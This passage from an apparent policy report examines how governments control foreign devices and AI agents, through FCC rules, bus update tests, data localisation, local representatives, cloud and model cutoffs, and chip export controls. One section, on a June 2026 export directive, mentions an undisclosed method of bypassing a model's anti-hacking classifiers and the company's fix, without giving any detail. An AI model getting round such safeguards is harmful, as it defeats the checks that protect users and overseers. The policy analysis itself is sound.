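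For most other devices, the United States relies on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorise nearly every product that emits radio waves before it goes on sale. The FCC keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that it cannot authorise. Until late 2025, the list mainly covered equipment from named companies such as Huawei. It then expanded to whole categories of foreign-made products: drones in December 2025, consumer routers in March 2026, and power inverters and mobile robots in July. Inverters convert the current from solar panels and batteries for use on the grid. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026) describes this as a shift away from the Commerce Department powers behind the car rule.

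The security argument is much the same as for cars. The FCC's July notice, *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), quotes a government finding that foreign firms could turn off inverters remotely and that hostile actors could take control of robots. In November 2024, someone operating from China disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere, in an incident linked to a commercial dispute between two suppliers.

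But these entries cover products from every foreign country, including allies, and a manufacturer that wants an exemption must submit a plan for making its product in the United States. Making a device in the United States does not cut its link to a server in China, so the FCC's rules look at least partly like industrial policy. The car rule is better aimed at remote control because it is based on who controls the software and the company.

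Both sets of rules leave older devices alone. Models that the FCC approved before their category joined the list can still be imported and sold. In July 2026 the FCC proposed to end those imports and sales for drones and other equipment from nine companies, though owners could keep flying drones they already own, according to sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026). The FCC has been stricter about parts. Since 13 October it has refused to approve devices with certain chips from companies named on the list, and that month it barred two products because they contained components from a Huawei subsidiary, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*.

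The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies to connected products wherever they come from. Their makers must design them securely and supply security updates for as long as people are likely to use them, normally at least five years. From September 2026, makers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and from December 2027 they must meet the remaining duties. Nannini and colleagues note that a European standards body is writing 17 standards for particular kinds of product, including routers, connected consumer devices, web browsers and VPNs. Browsers and VPNs are software, which makes the Act more relevant to agents than anything on the FCC's list.

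### Updates and the Norwegian buses

A regulator approves a device before sale, but its maker can alter it with an update soon afterwards. In 2025 Ruter, which organises public transport in and around Oslo, investigated what a manufacturer could do through updates. It took a new electric bus from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL into a disused mine to examine them in isolation.

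Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could reach the control system for its bus's battery and power supply over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM, to update software and diagnose faults. In theory, it could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras were not connected to the internet, so they could not send pictures. Ruter also reported weaknesses in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses, which the platform's owner has since fixed. The VDL bus could not receive updates remotely.

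Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever misused its access. A rule requiring a Norwegian SIM would have made little difference, because Yutong could have reached the bus just as easily through a Norwegian network.

The trade magazine article *Norway stages European 'Cyberbus-Gate'* (Nahverkehrs-praxis) criticises Ruter for comparing a new connected bus with an older one that had no online functions. The criticism is fair, since Ruter's test can't show whether a modern European bus would be any safer. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026) reports that a Danish review found no documented security gap specific to Chinese buses. Modern buses of any make probably allow remote access. They differ in which government can give the manufacturer orders, and Ruter's test can't measure that.

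Ruter responded with technical measures. The Yutong bus has only one connection between its critical systems and the outside world, so Ruter can easily disconnect it. Ruter can also delay incoming signals and inspect updates before they reach the bus. It is building firewalls to do this and will require stronger security from future suppliers. It expects securing buses to become harder as manufacturers integrate each bus's systems more closely and add automated driving.

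In response, Movia, Denmark's largest transit agency, plans to tighten its security, according to Hemmer-Hansen's *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* (2026). In August 2026 the Norwegian transport ministry proposed letting public buyers depart from the requirement for zero-emission buses where security demands it, as Tu.no's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026) reported. The American car rule would not help with buses, because it exempts vehicles over 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), for which BIS planned a separate rule.

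Blocking updates altogether can be worse than allowing them. When the FCC put foreign drones and routers on its Covered List, its rules would have stopped devices already in American homes from receiving security fixes. In one of the Chinese hacking campaigns the government cited against foreign routers, the attackers mostly used old Cisco and Netgear models whose makers no longer issued such fixes. The FCC has waived the restriction until at least January 2029 for updates that protect consumers, according to its *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026).

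Manufacturers generally don't have to file anything with the FCC before making minor changes, which can include software updates. So a foreign maker whose new products the United States considers too dangerous to approve can still change the software on its old ones, and the government has to trust it to send only fixes. Ruter's method of holding updates back to inspect them first seems better, although few home router owners could do this.

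### From robots to software

Suppose the Singaporean company behind the shopping agent also runs delivery robots in Santiago. The robots depend on much more than the agent does. Each one needs a mobile connection, an importer and approval for its radio, and the company needs people in the city to charge and repair it. Chile can act against any of these, and the company can't replace them by renting a server elsewhere.

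| Control | Delivery robot | Agent in a phone app | Agent on a website |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIM and network contract | The robot's own | The phone's, which every other app also uses | The user's, which serves everything else online |
| Approval before sale | Radio regulator and customs | Review by Apple or Google | None in most countries |
| Updates | Sent to the robot, where a local owner may be able to hold them | New versions pass through the app store; changes on the server do not | All on the operator's server |

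The woman in Santiago does have a SIM and an approved phone, but the government can't learn anything about the agent from them. Her phone company could disconnect her, which would also cut off her calls, banking and messages. The phone's approval covered its radio, not the apps she would install later.

The Cyber Resilience Act partly fills this gap in Europe. It treats software that people download as a product, along with any servers that the maker designed to make it work, so it would cover the shopping agent's app and much of the program in Singapore. It mostly excludes agents that people use only through a website. Its requirements are about security, so an agent could meet them all and still buy the wrong ticket.

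American rules have begun to mention AI, but only as part of machines. The FCC's definition of an advanced robotic device includes the model weights that control how a robot moves, whether they run on the robot or on a remote server, according to Wiley's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). Whether a robot counts as foreign depends on the share of its parts, by cost, that come from the United States. The FCC's entry for these devices would therefore not cover an American-built robot that takes its instructions from a model in China, but it could cover a Danish robot that uses an American model.

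The car rule comes closer to dealing with a foreign operator. It bars companies under Chinese or Russian control from offering commercial services with self-driving cars, which BIS expects to include robotaxis, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues Final Rule to Address Connected Vehicle National Security Concerns*. A government could write a similar ban for software agents, based on who controls the operator. That ban would be much harder to enforce, because police can impound a robotaxi company's cars, but the operator of a web-based agent may have nothing in the country to seize.

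Ruter's approach as a customer may carry over to AI agents better than any of these approvals. A Chilean hospital that buys a foreign agent doesn't need a SIM rule or import licence to insist on seeing changes before they take effect, keeping a log and being able to switch the agent off. It can refuse to pay if the operator won't agree. Someone who installs a free shopping agent has no such bargaining power.

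Ruter can cut a bus off from Yutong's servers and still run the bus, but even a large buyer of an AI agent would lose the use of it by cutting it off from the operator's server. The hospital's agent could keep working after the hospital had shut out the foreign developer only if it ran on the hospital's own computers, for instance with an open-weight model.

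## Do data localisation and local-office rules make foreign operators comply?

Ruter could test and disconnect its Chinese bus because the bus was in Norway. Some governments seek similar power over foreign online services through two kinds of rule. A data localisation rule requires a company to store or process certain data in the country, and a local presence rule requires it to have an office, a representative or assets there.

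A court can use a foreign operator's local data, staff and money in different ways. If the operator of the shopping agent kept its Chilean customers' records on a server in Santiago, a judge could send police to search the server without asking Singapore for help. Staff in Chile could answer the regulator's questions, and a judge could punish them if the company disobeyed. A court could also collect a fine from the operator's money in a Chilean bank, as a Brazilian court did from the frozen accounts of X and Starlink.

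Data localisation and local-office rules work only once the operator obeys them, so Chile would need another way to put pressure on a company that has nothing there yet. Russia used a network block, India stopped card companies from taking on new customers, and Turkey set penalties that grew heavier over several months.

### LinkedIn in Russia

Since September 2015, Russian law has required companies to store Russians' personal data on servers in Russia. LinkedIn was the first major foreign service on which the regulator, Roskomnadzor, tested the law. *Russia starts blocking LinkedIn website after court ruling* (Tsvetkova and Osborn, 2016) reports that LinkedIn had more than 6 million registered users in Russia. The company had no office there, and *Russian Appellate Court Upholds LinkedIn Block in Russia* (Kulikova and Zhevid, 2016) describes the case as the first against a foreign company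 without one.

A Moscow court ruled against LinkedIn on 4 August 2016, a higher court upheld the decision on 10 November, and Roskomnadzor ordered internet providers to block the site a week later. Elterman summarises the reasoning in *Why LinkedIn was banned in Russia*. Russian law applied because LinkedIn showed visitors from Russia a Russian-language version by default and carried advertisements in Russian. The court used WHOIS, a public register of who owns internet names and addresses, to conclude that the servers were in the United States, and did not think a closer investigation was necessary. It also held against LinkedIn that the company had not answered the regulator's warning and had sent nobody to the first hearing.

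A LinkedIn spokeswoman said at the time that the company still wanted to meet the regulator, but they never reached a settlement and the block has now lasted ten years. In September 2026 LinkedIn applied to register its name and logo as Russian trade marks, according to ПРАЙМ's *LinkedIn подала две заявки на регистрацию товарных знаков в России* (2026). This is weak evidence that it plans to return, since companies often register trade marks just to stop others from using them.

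Complying with the rule was possible. Microsoft, which was buying LinkedIn at the time, had passed a Roskomnadzor inspection that same year. Microsoft probably had far more to lose than LinkedIn, because it sold software to businesses all over Russia, while Russians made up only about 1% of LinkedIn's members.

Roskomnadzor presented the LinkedIn block as part of a wider success, saying that Google, Uber, eBay and Booking.com had already taken steps to move their data, according to IBTimes UK's *Russia to block access to LinkedIn following court ruling on user data* (2016). Later fines make such claims hard to trust. A Russian court fined Google in 2021 for not moving Russians' data. Apple told the authorities in 2018 that it had moved its data, and in August 2021 Roskomnadzor listed it among companies that had begun to comply, as The Moscow Times (2021) reported. A court still fined Apple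 in 2022, according to East-West Digital News' *Russia fines Apple for violating personal data law*. Apple may have moved only some of the data, or the regulator may have applied a harsher standard after Russia invaded Ukraine. Outsiders can't tell, because nobody published an inspection of the servers.

The fines were too small to matter to large companies. In August 2021 a Moscow court fined Facebook 15 million roubles (about $200,000) and Twitter 17 million for repeat offences, when the maximum fine was 18 million. In 2022 a court fined Hotels.com 1 million roubles, although the company had stopped doing business in Russia that April, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2022).

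Russia also passed a law in 2021 that required large foreign sites to open a Russian office, with heavier penalties. JURIST's *Russia fines Google, sues WhatsApp for violating data localisation law* (2021) lists among them a ban on collecting Russians' data and limits on payments from Russia to the company. Google already had a Russian subsidiary, and the authorities seized its bank account. Google said this left the subsidiary unable to pay its staff and suppliers, and the subsidiary filed for bankruptcy. When a court fined Google again in 2023 over data storage, Russia could do little to collect, according to The Republic's *Russian court fines Google for failing to store personal data* (2023). The local office had let Russia seize Google's money once, but afterwards Google had no business in the country that Russia could act against.

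### Card data in India

India had more success with a similar rule. The Reserve Bank of India's circular *Storage of Payment System Data* (2018) gave payment companies six months to store all data on the payments they handle "only in India". Its stated purpose was "unfettered supervisory access". Companies had to report compliance by 15 October 2018 and then submit a report from an approved outside auditor.

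The rule covers storage, so companies may still process payments outside India. According to the question-and-answer version of the Reserve Bank of India's *Storage of Payment System Data*, a company that does so must bring the data back to India and delete it abroad within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is shorter. For a cross-border payment, it may keep a copy of the Indian part abroad.

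Three American card companies had still not satisfied the central bank two and a half years after the deadline. In its order on Mastercard, the Reserve Bank of India (2021) said it had given the company plenty of time and opportunity to comply. It barred all three from taking on new Indian customers but let existing cards keep working.

| Company | Bar began | Bar lifted | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
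| Diners Club | 1 May 2021 | 9 November 2021 | About 6 months |
| Mastercard | 22 July 2021 | 16 June 2022 | About 11 months |
| American Express | 1 May 2021 | 24 August 2022 | Nearly 16 months |

The central bank lifted all three bars after what it called "satisfactory compliance", including Mastercard's in June 2022 (Reserve Bank of India (2022)). The bars were costly. American Express's active cards in India fell about 9%, from 1.5 million when the central bank announced its bar to 1.36 million in June 2022, according to BQ Prime's *RBI Lifts Business Restrictions Placed On American Express* (2022). Mastercard saw India as a key market for growth and had invested billions of dollars there (The Wire (2022)).

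India had several advantages over Russia. A card network needs the central bank's authorisation to operate, and it reaches customers through banks that the central bank also supervises. Customers can't use a VPN to get a card that banks aren't allowed to issue. The central bank had auditors to examine the companies' systems, whereas the Russian court relied on a public register. The companies could also meet the central bank's demand without changing what they sold. Even so, the quickest of the three took more than three years to comply, which suggests that the 2018 deadline alone had little effect.

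### Turkey's staged penalties

A Turkish law passed in July 2020 required social networks with more than a million daily visits from Turkey to name a local representative. The representative must handle court orders to remove content within 48 hours, according to Inquirer's *Turkey hits Twitter, Pinterest with advertising bans* (2021). The networks also had to store Turkish users' data in the country, but the law's staged penalties were for failing to name a representative.

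Turkey's regulator fined social networks without a local representative 10 million lira (about $1.3 million) on 4 November 2020, and another 30 million on 11 December. The third stage was a ban on advertising. In the last two stages the regulator could slow a network's traffic by 50% and then by up to 90%, according to CEETV's *Turkey bans ads on Twitter, Periscope, Pinterest* (2021). A network that appointed a representative would have to pay only a quarter of its fines.

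YouTube complied after the second fine, and TikTok followed. By 19 January 2021 Dailymotion, LinkedIn and the Russian network VKontakte had also complied, and Facebook had agreed to on 18 January (Al-Monitor, 2021). *Turkey slaps ad ban on Twitter under new social media law* (Sezer and Butler, 2021) reports that on 19 January Turkey's regulator banned advertising on Twitter, its video service Periscope, and Pinterest. Twitter announced in March that it would set up a Turkish company, so the regulator never had to slow its traffic.

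Global Voices' *Turkey reins in social media* (2021) concludes that "the fines worked", but the timing suggests that the advertising ban mattered at least as much. Google could easily afford $5 million in fines, but the ban would have stopped Turkish businesses from buying advertisements on YouTube, which gave in only weeks before it was due. Facebook agreed the day before the regulator acted, and Twitter held out through two fines but gave in about two months into the ban. The networks knew what the next stage would be and when it might come, so they could weigh giving in against waiting. They could not do this in Russia, where fines stayed small for years while a block remained possible at any time.

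LinkedIn named a representative in Turkey four years after letting Russia block it. Naming a representative costs much less than moving data to another country, and LinkedIn could keep its users' records where they were.

### Russia's AI law

In March 2026 the Russian government proposed extending localisation to AI models. Its draft law would have let the state ban or restrict "cross-border" AI. A lawyer quoted by state media took this to include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because they send users' data to developers abroad. Models with more than 500,000 daily users would have had to store Russian users' data in the country for three years, Osborn reported for Reuters. OpenAI already did not serve Russia, so banning ChatGPT would mainly have affected people who reached it through a VPN or a reseller.

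In June, the government removed the power to ban foreign models. One reason, according to Infox.ru's *В России передумали запрещать нейросети до 2032 года* (2026), which cites the newspaper Izvestia, was that many Russian services run on open foreign models, and a sudden switch to domestic ones could have slowed Russian AI. The law that took effect on 1 September 2026 is narrower. It covers general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters and creates two privileged categories, "sovereign" and "national" models.

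To qualify as sovereign or national, a model must have a developer under Russian control, and it must generate its answers and store data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. It must also conform to Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), the developer of a sovereign model must be able to reproduce its whole development, including training, while a national model may use foreign components under an open-source licence.

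Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that the government may reserve sensitive uses, such as state information systems, for models in these categories. Foreign models already used in those areas by March 2027 can stay until September 2032 if the data stays in Russia. The Association of European Businesses' *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) notes that the authorities have not yet set penalties. It is therefore too early to say whether the law changes what foreign companies do. The older data law still applies, and the LinkedIn block remains a precedent for enforcing it.

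Yandex had already built a version of its YandexGPT model from the weights of Qwen, the open-weight model from China's Alibaba, and T-Bank had built its models on Qwen too, according to *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026). A Russian company can run such a model in Moscow without Alibaba's agreement, which gives the state a local company and a local data centre to regulate. But Alibaba does not have to comply with anything, and whatever it trained into the model comes with the weights.

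### Naming a representative

The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI law require much less than Russia's or Turkey's rules do. The AI Act requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it before offering a high-risk system there. Since August 2025, a similar duty has applied to foreign developers of general-purpose models, with an exception for most open-source ones. The representative keeps the technical documents, gives them to the authorities on request and answers their questions. A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the authorities why.

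The provider does not need an office, staff, servers or money in the EU, and it can pay a law firm to act as its representative. The duty to appoint a representative for high-risk systems starts only in December 2027. A shopping agent would probably not be high-risk, so the Singaporean operator would not need a representative under the Act, though the American company that supplies the model might.

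South Korea's law, in force since January 2026, requires foreign companies to appoint a domestic representative only if they pass a threshold, such as a million daily users in Korea or worldwide revenue of a trillion won (roughly $700 million). The maximum fine for not having one is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines in the first year. But the law treats a representative's breach of its duties as the company's own.

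These duties help regulators contact foreign companies. The Russian court complained that LinkedIn had not answered letters, and a representative at least gives a regulator an address to write to. DeepSeek named a Korean representative in 2025 before it changed its data practices, but it was willing to talk. A company that ignores the rest of the law can also ignore the duty to name a representative, as Locatefamily.com did. The site published people's addresses and phone numbers, and the Dutch data protection authority fined it €525,000 in 2021 for having no representative in the EU.

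A representative is more useful when it is financially liable. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules on defective products, which cover software, let an injured person claim compensation from the authorised representative if the manufacturer is outside the EU. Representatives may check their clients more carefully or require them to have insurance, and the riskiest operators may be unable to find a representative. The rules cover injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a customer whose agent bought the wrong ticket could not claim under them.

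### What the rules cost

Most figures on the cost of localisation come from simulations. In 2014 the European Centre for International Political Economy, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, estimated that data rules that seven governments had passed or proposed would reduce economic output by between 0.1% in India and 1.7% in Vietnam. Its researchers scored each country's rules, estimated how such rules affect productivity, and put the result into a model of world trade. Some of the rules never took effect in the form studied. A loss of output is plausible, because companies that must run servers in many countries lose the savings of running a few large data centres, but the percentages depend heavily on the scoring. The estimates also leave out any benefit to supervision, which was India's reason for the rule.

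Localisation would be more expensive for AI services if a government required local computation as well as local storage. Ordinary disks can hold a customer's records, but running a large model takes specialised chips. Kuteynikov and Popovets describe how Russian companies, which cannot legally buy the most advanced Western chips, run their models on a mixture of Chinese chips and Western ones bought before the restrictions or smuggled in. A smaller country without such restrictions could buy the chips, but it would still have to pay for data centres that foreign operators might not think worth using.

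Some companies will leave rather than comply. LinkedIn accepted the loss of 6 million registered users, and X closed its Brazilian office before the court demanded a new representative. Such departures may suit a government that mainly wants to keep its residents' data at home, but not one that wants them to have a good service. The thresholds in Turkey and South Korea limit the problem by exempting small foreign services, which are the most likely to leave. But this means the rules miss the small operators that Swire calls mice.

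### Use against critics

Rules that put a company's servers and staff within reach of a country's courts also put them within reach of its police. When Russia blocked LinkedIn, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 called on the authorities to reverse the decision and bring the law into line with human rights standards (ARTICLE 19's *Russia* (2016)). Had LinkedIn complied with the data localisation rule, the employment records and contacts of millions of Russians would have been on servers that the security services could search. Google has faced Russian demands about what users can read as well as where it keeps their data, and courts have fined it for failing to delete information about the war in Ukraine that the authorities call false.

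In Turkey, the link to censorship is explicit because the representative's job is to handle removal orders. When the law was new, the digital-rights group EFF warned that it could chill free expression. In May 2023, just before a presidential election, Twitter restricted some accounts in Turkey after the authorities demanded it. Having a representative also does not protect a network from being blocked. Turkey blocked Instagram for more than a week in August 2024, although Instagram's owner had complied with the law three years earlier.

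The Indian rule has drawn less criticism of this kind. It covers payment records, which banks already have to show their supervisor, and the central bank used the rule only to see those records. A localisation rule for AI agents could draw more or less criticism depending on the data it covers. Records of what an agent bought are much like card data, but people also tell agents about their health, their politics and their plans. Keeping those conversations on a local server would help a regulator investigate a dishonest operator, but would also help police investigate the operator's customers.

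### What is left to localise

Suppose Chile applied India's rule to shopping agents, so that an operator could process requests anywhere but had to store the records only in Chile and delete foreign copies within a day. The airline, the hotel and the bank already hold the records of the trip in Chile. The operator in Singapore would add the woman's conversation with the agent and a log of the agent's steps. If it deleted these after the booking, as a company that cares about privacy might, it would comply with the rule without keeping any records in Chile. For localisation to be useful, Chile would also have to require operators to keep a log.

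The operator's suppliers create another problem, because the American model provider also receives part of the conversation at each step. Model providers commonly keep such requests for some weeks to look for misuse. A 24-hour limit would make it harder for them to notice, for example, that someone was using the shopping agent to test stolen cards. India can check deletion through auditors because it licenses a manageable number of payment companies, whereas Chile would have to check every operator and every company abroad that receives data from an operator's agent.

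Suppose the woman adds three nights in Peru. The agent sends her name and passport number to a hotel in Cusco and uses a mapping service in a third country. If Peru and Chile both required records of the trip to stay only within their borders, the operator could not obey both. India avoided this conflict by letting companies keep some cross-border payment data in both countries. But a cross-border card payment usually involves two countries, while an agent may use services in ten during one task and choose some of them as it goes along.

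A complete log in Santiago would let a judge read what the agent had done but not stop it, because the program would still run in Singapore and the model in the United States. Chile would have a machine to switch off only if the computation were local too. An operator could run an open-weight model locally, as Russian companies have done with Qwen. To do the same with a closed model, it would have to persuade a developer that guards its weights to put them in a building that a Chilean court can search.

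Local computation makes some sense for the sensitive state systems that Russia's law singles out, because the government is the customer and can require it in the contract. For an agent that anyone can use through a website, Chile would have to find the operator and have a credible penalty for refusing. India had one because of its licences, and Turkey because of its advertising market. Neither kind of penalty would work on a gang of fraudsters, who may need no local data beyond a list of Chilean phone numbers.

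## Who can have an agent cut off by its cloud host or model provider?

A gang of fraudsters with no office, licence or data in Chile still has to run its agent on some computer. Most operators rent that computer from a cloud host and buy access to another company's model. Either company can stop the agent within minutes by closing the operator's account, and both may be outside Chile. The government best placed to make a company do this is usually that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for the largest hosts and model providers is the United States.

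### What each company can see and do

A cloud host knows who pays the bill, which machines the customer rents, how heavily they are used and how much data flows in and out. It could often monitor more than this. Tan (2026) notes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that cloud companies have the technical means to monitor what customers run but generally say they don't, partly to protect privacy.

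A model provider learns more about an agent's work than a cloud host does, because its model has to process each request. The host of the shopping agent sees a small program running day and night, while the American model provider sees the flight dates, the 400,000-peso limit and every step the model proposes. The provider may not know that the customer lives in Santiago, since all the requests arrive through the operator's account.

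| | Cloud host | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Normally sees | Customer's name and payment details, machines rented, volume of traffic | Operator's account, text of each request and answer |
| Normally doesn't see | What the program is doing | Who the operator's customers are, what the program did with an answer |
| Can do | Suspend the account, shut down the server | Suspend the account, refuse single requests, switch to a weaker model |

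Anthropic applies several of a model provider's tools to Claude Fable 5, one of its strongest models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for requests that could help with hacking. When they block a request, a weaker model answers it instead. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round these safeguards.

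Closing an account stops only what depends on that account. An operator that loses access to one model can often switch to another with small changes to its program, and one that loses its host can copy the program to another host. To keep a determined operator out, many companies would have to refuse the same customer, so they would need to know who the customer is.

### Making cloud companies check their customers

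Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that governments use cloud companies much as they use banks and airlines. A bank must verify its customers, keep records and refuse suspicious transfers, and an airline must check its passengers and sometimes deny boarding. Cloud companies would similarly protect models from theft, keep records of who used how much computing power, verify customers and some of what they do, and cut off those who break the rules. One example of this last role is disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm.

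The paper's case for feasibility rests on data the companies already collect for billing. A host can probably use these data to tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing power the work takes. It would have to look at the customer's code and data to tell what data went into the training or whether the developer ran a required safety test.

Heim and colleagues designed their proposal for the largest AI developers, whose computing jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. The shopping agent's program uses so little computing power that a host looking for such jobs would not notice it. The proposal also leaves out companies that sell access to a finished model, although Heim and colleagues suggest the same four roles could be useful there.

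In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order on AI set out to make cloud companies verify foreign customers and report any that trained very capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 technical controls on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Provider records are rated "currently deployable" because the companies already collect them. Software that recognises AI training from a machine's activity has the same rating, but only where customers cooperate. In one set of tests such software was 95% accurate, but nobody had systematically tested it on customers who were trying to disguise their work. Know-your-customer checks are rated one step lower, as "near-term". A single company can carry them out easily enough, but a customer it turns away can divide its work among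 several others or go to another country.

*Beyond Training*, by the same researcher, applies the scale to controls on models in use. Fifteen of its 20 controls rely on technology that large companies already sell or run. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, though a second rater who scored seven of the controls agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. *Beyond Training* finds that this readiness holds only if the company running the model cooperates and its users are not especially skilled. No control is adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

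Both papers find that these controls miss people who run models on their own machines, like the man in Valparaíso.

Identity checks are also harder to apply to the use of models than to their training. A company that trains a large model is a big customer with a long contract, whereas requests to a finished model come in huge numbers, often from other programs. Checking the shopping agent's operator would reveal nothing about the woman in Santiago, and checking a relay service would identify only the reseller.

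### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strict safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received a US government export-control directive requiring it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The directive gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

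The directive applied by nationality. It covered a Chilean student in Boston but not an American living in Santiago, so an ordinary geoblock would have wrongly admitted the student and blocked the American. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so the company switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

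Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The law firm warned its clients to check more than who logs in to Claude directly, because a foreign employee could also reach a controlled model through an internal tool or autonomous agent. If the shopping agent had run on Fable 5, it would have stopped that Friday evening, but its operator could have moved it to an older Claude model or a competitor's model the same night.

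Anthropic complied but objected. It called the flaw narrow and said other public models could find the same software weaknesses. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process Congress had written into law. Most public information about the flaw comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in calling it minor.

The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to a letter that Fortune (2026) quoted, and Anthropic restored it to a group of American organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more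 often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

A government can withdraw a hosted model from the whole world in one evening if the developer is within its jurisdiction and has not released the weights. Other governments could only ask for access to be restored. G7 leaders reportedly discussed a special channel for trusted allies (Chavez 2026, *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*).

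We can learn less from the case about stopping one particular agent. The directive named no operator, and trying to sort hundreds of millions of users by nationality forced Anthropic to shut everything down. An order to close one operator's account would have been much easier to carry out, though the operator might soon have opened another under a different name.

### American chips in other countries

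The US government can also influence foreign companies' data centres, because many of them depend on American chips. For years it did not restrict the renting of those chips. In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS, the Commerce Department bureau behind the connected-car rule, advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could therefore legally rent one.

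Tan reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 rented Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and that Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 chips.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate such rentals by bringing remote access under export-control law. The House passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and it went to a Senate committee. Senators from both parties had introduced a matching bill the month before (Senator Dave McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The bill would also cover data centres inside the United States, where BIS has few ways to stop a foreign customer from renting chips.

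Supporters argue that it makes no sense to ban the sale of a chip while allowing its rental. Tan sets out several objections. China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths. Foreign data centres might switch to Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork, and American intelligence agencies would lose a possible way to see what Chinese developers are doing. Enforcement would also fall mostly on cloud companies, since BIS already struggles to police hardware shipments. A customer can hide behind a shell company or split a large job across several data centres.

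BIS had taken some smaller steps. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 made some chip sales to China conditional on the buyer running strict know-your-customer checks to keep out unauthorised remote users. In May, BIS reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies with a Chinese parent, even if those companies were outside China (BIS (2026)).

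A far broader rule took effect on 19 November, without waiting for Congress. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it to stop companies from getting round chip controls through data centres in third countries. The rule controls the supply of chips and does not regulate rental contracts. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule still applies if a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

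"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard AI chip of 2023, so INF Tech's 2,300 newer chips far exceeded the threshold. A single server with eight H100s, enough to run a good open-weight model for many users, is about 1% of the threshold. The rule can hinder a Chinese company that trains large models abroad, but it would hardly affect a gang that runs a few hundred copies of an agent.

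Exporters also need a licence to ship any advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, adds that the Commerce Department threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

Malaysia had a lot of investment at stake, having attracted RM123.5 billion for data centres and cloud services in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). On 18 November its trade minister said that local data centres should comply with the US AI chip rules (AsiaOne, 2026, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). Singapore's government said that it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get round other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends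 status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Malaysia has full legal authority over the buildings, the electricity and the staff, yet a data centre there may now have to turn away a Chinese customer that Malaysian law allows it to serve.

Further controls may follow. Lawmakers were trying in November to add several to the annual defence bill, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026).

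### Weaponized interdependence

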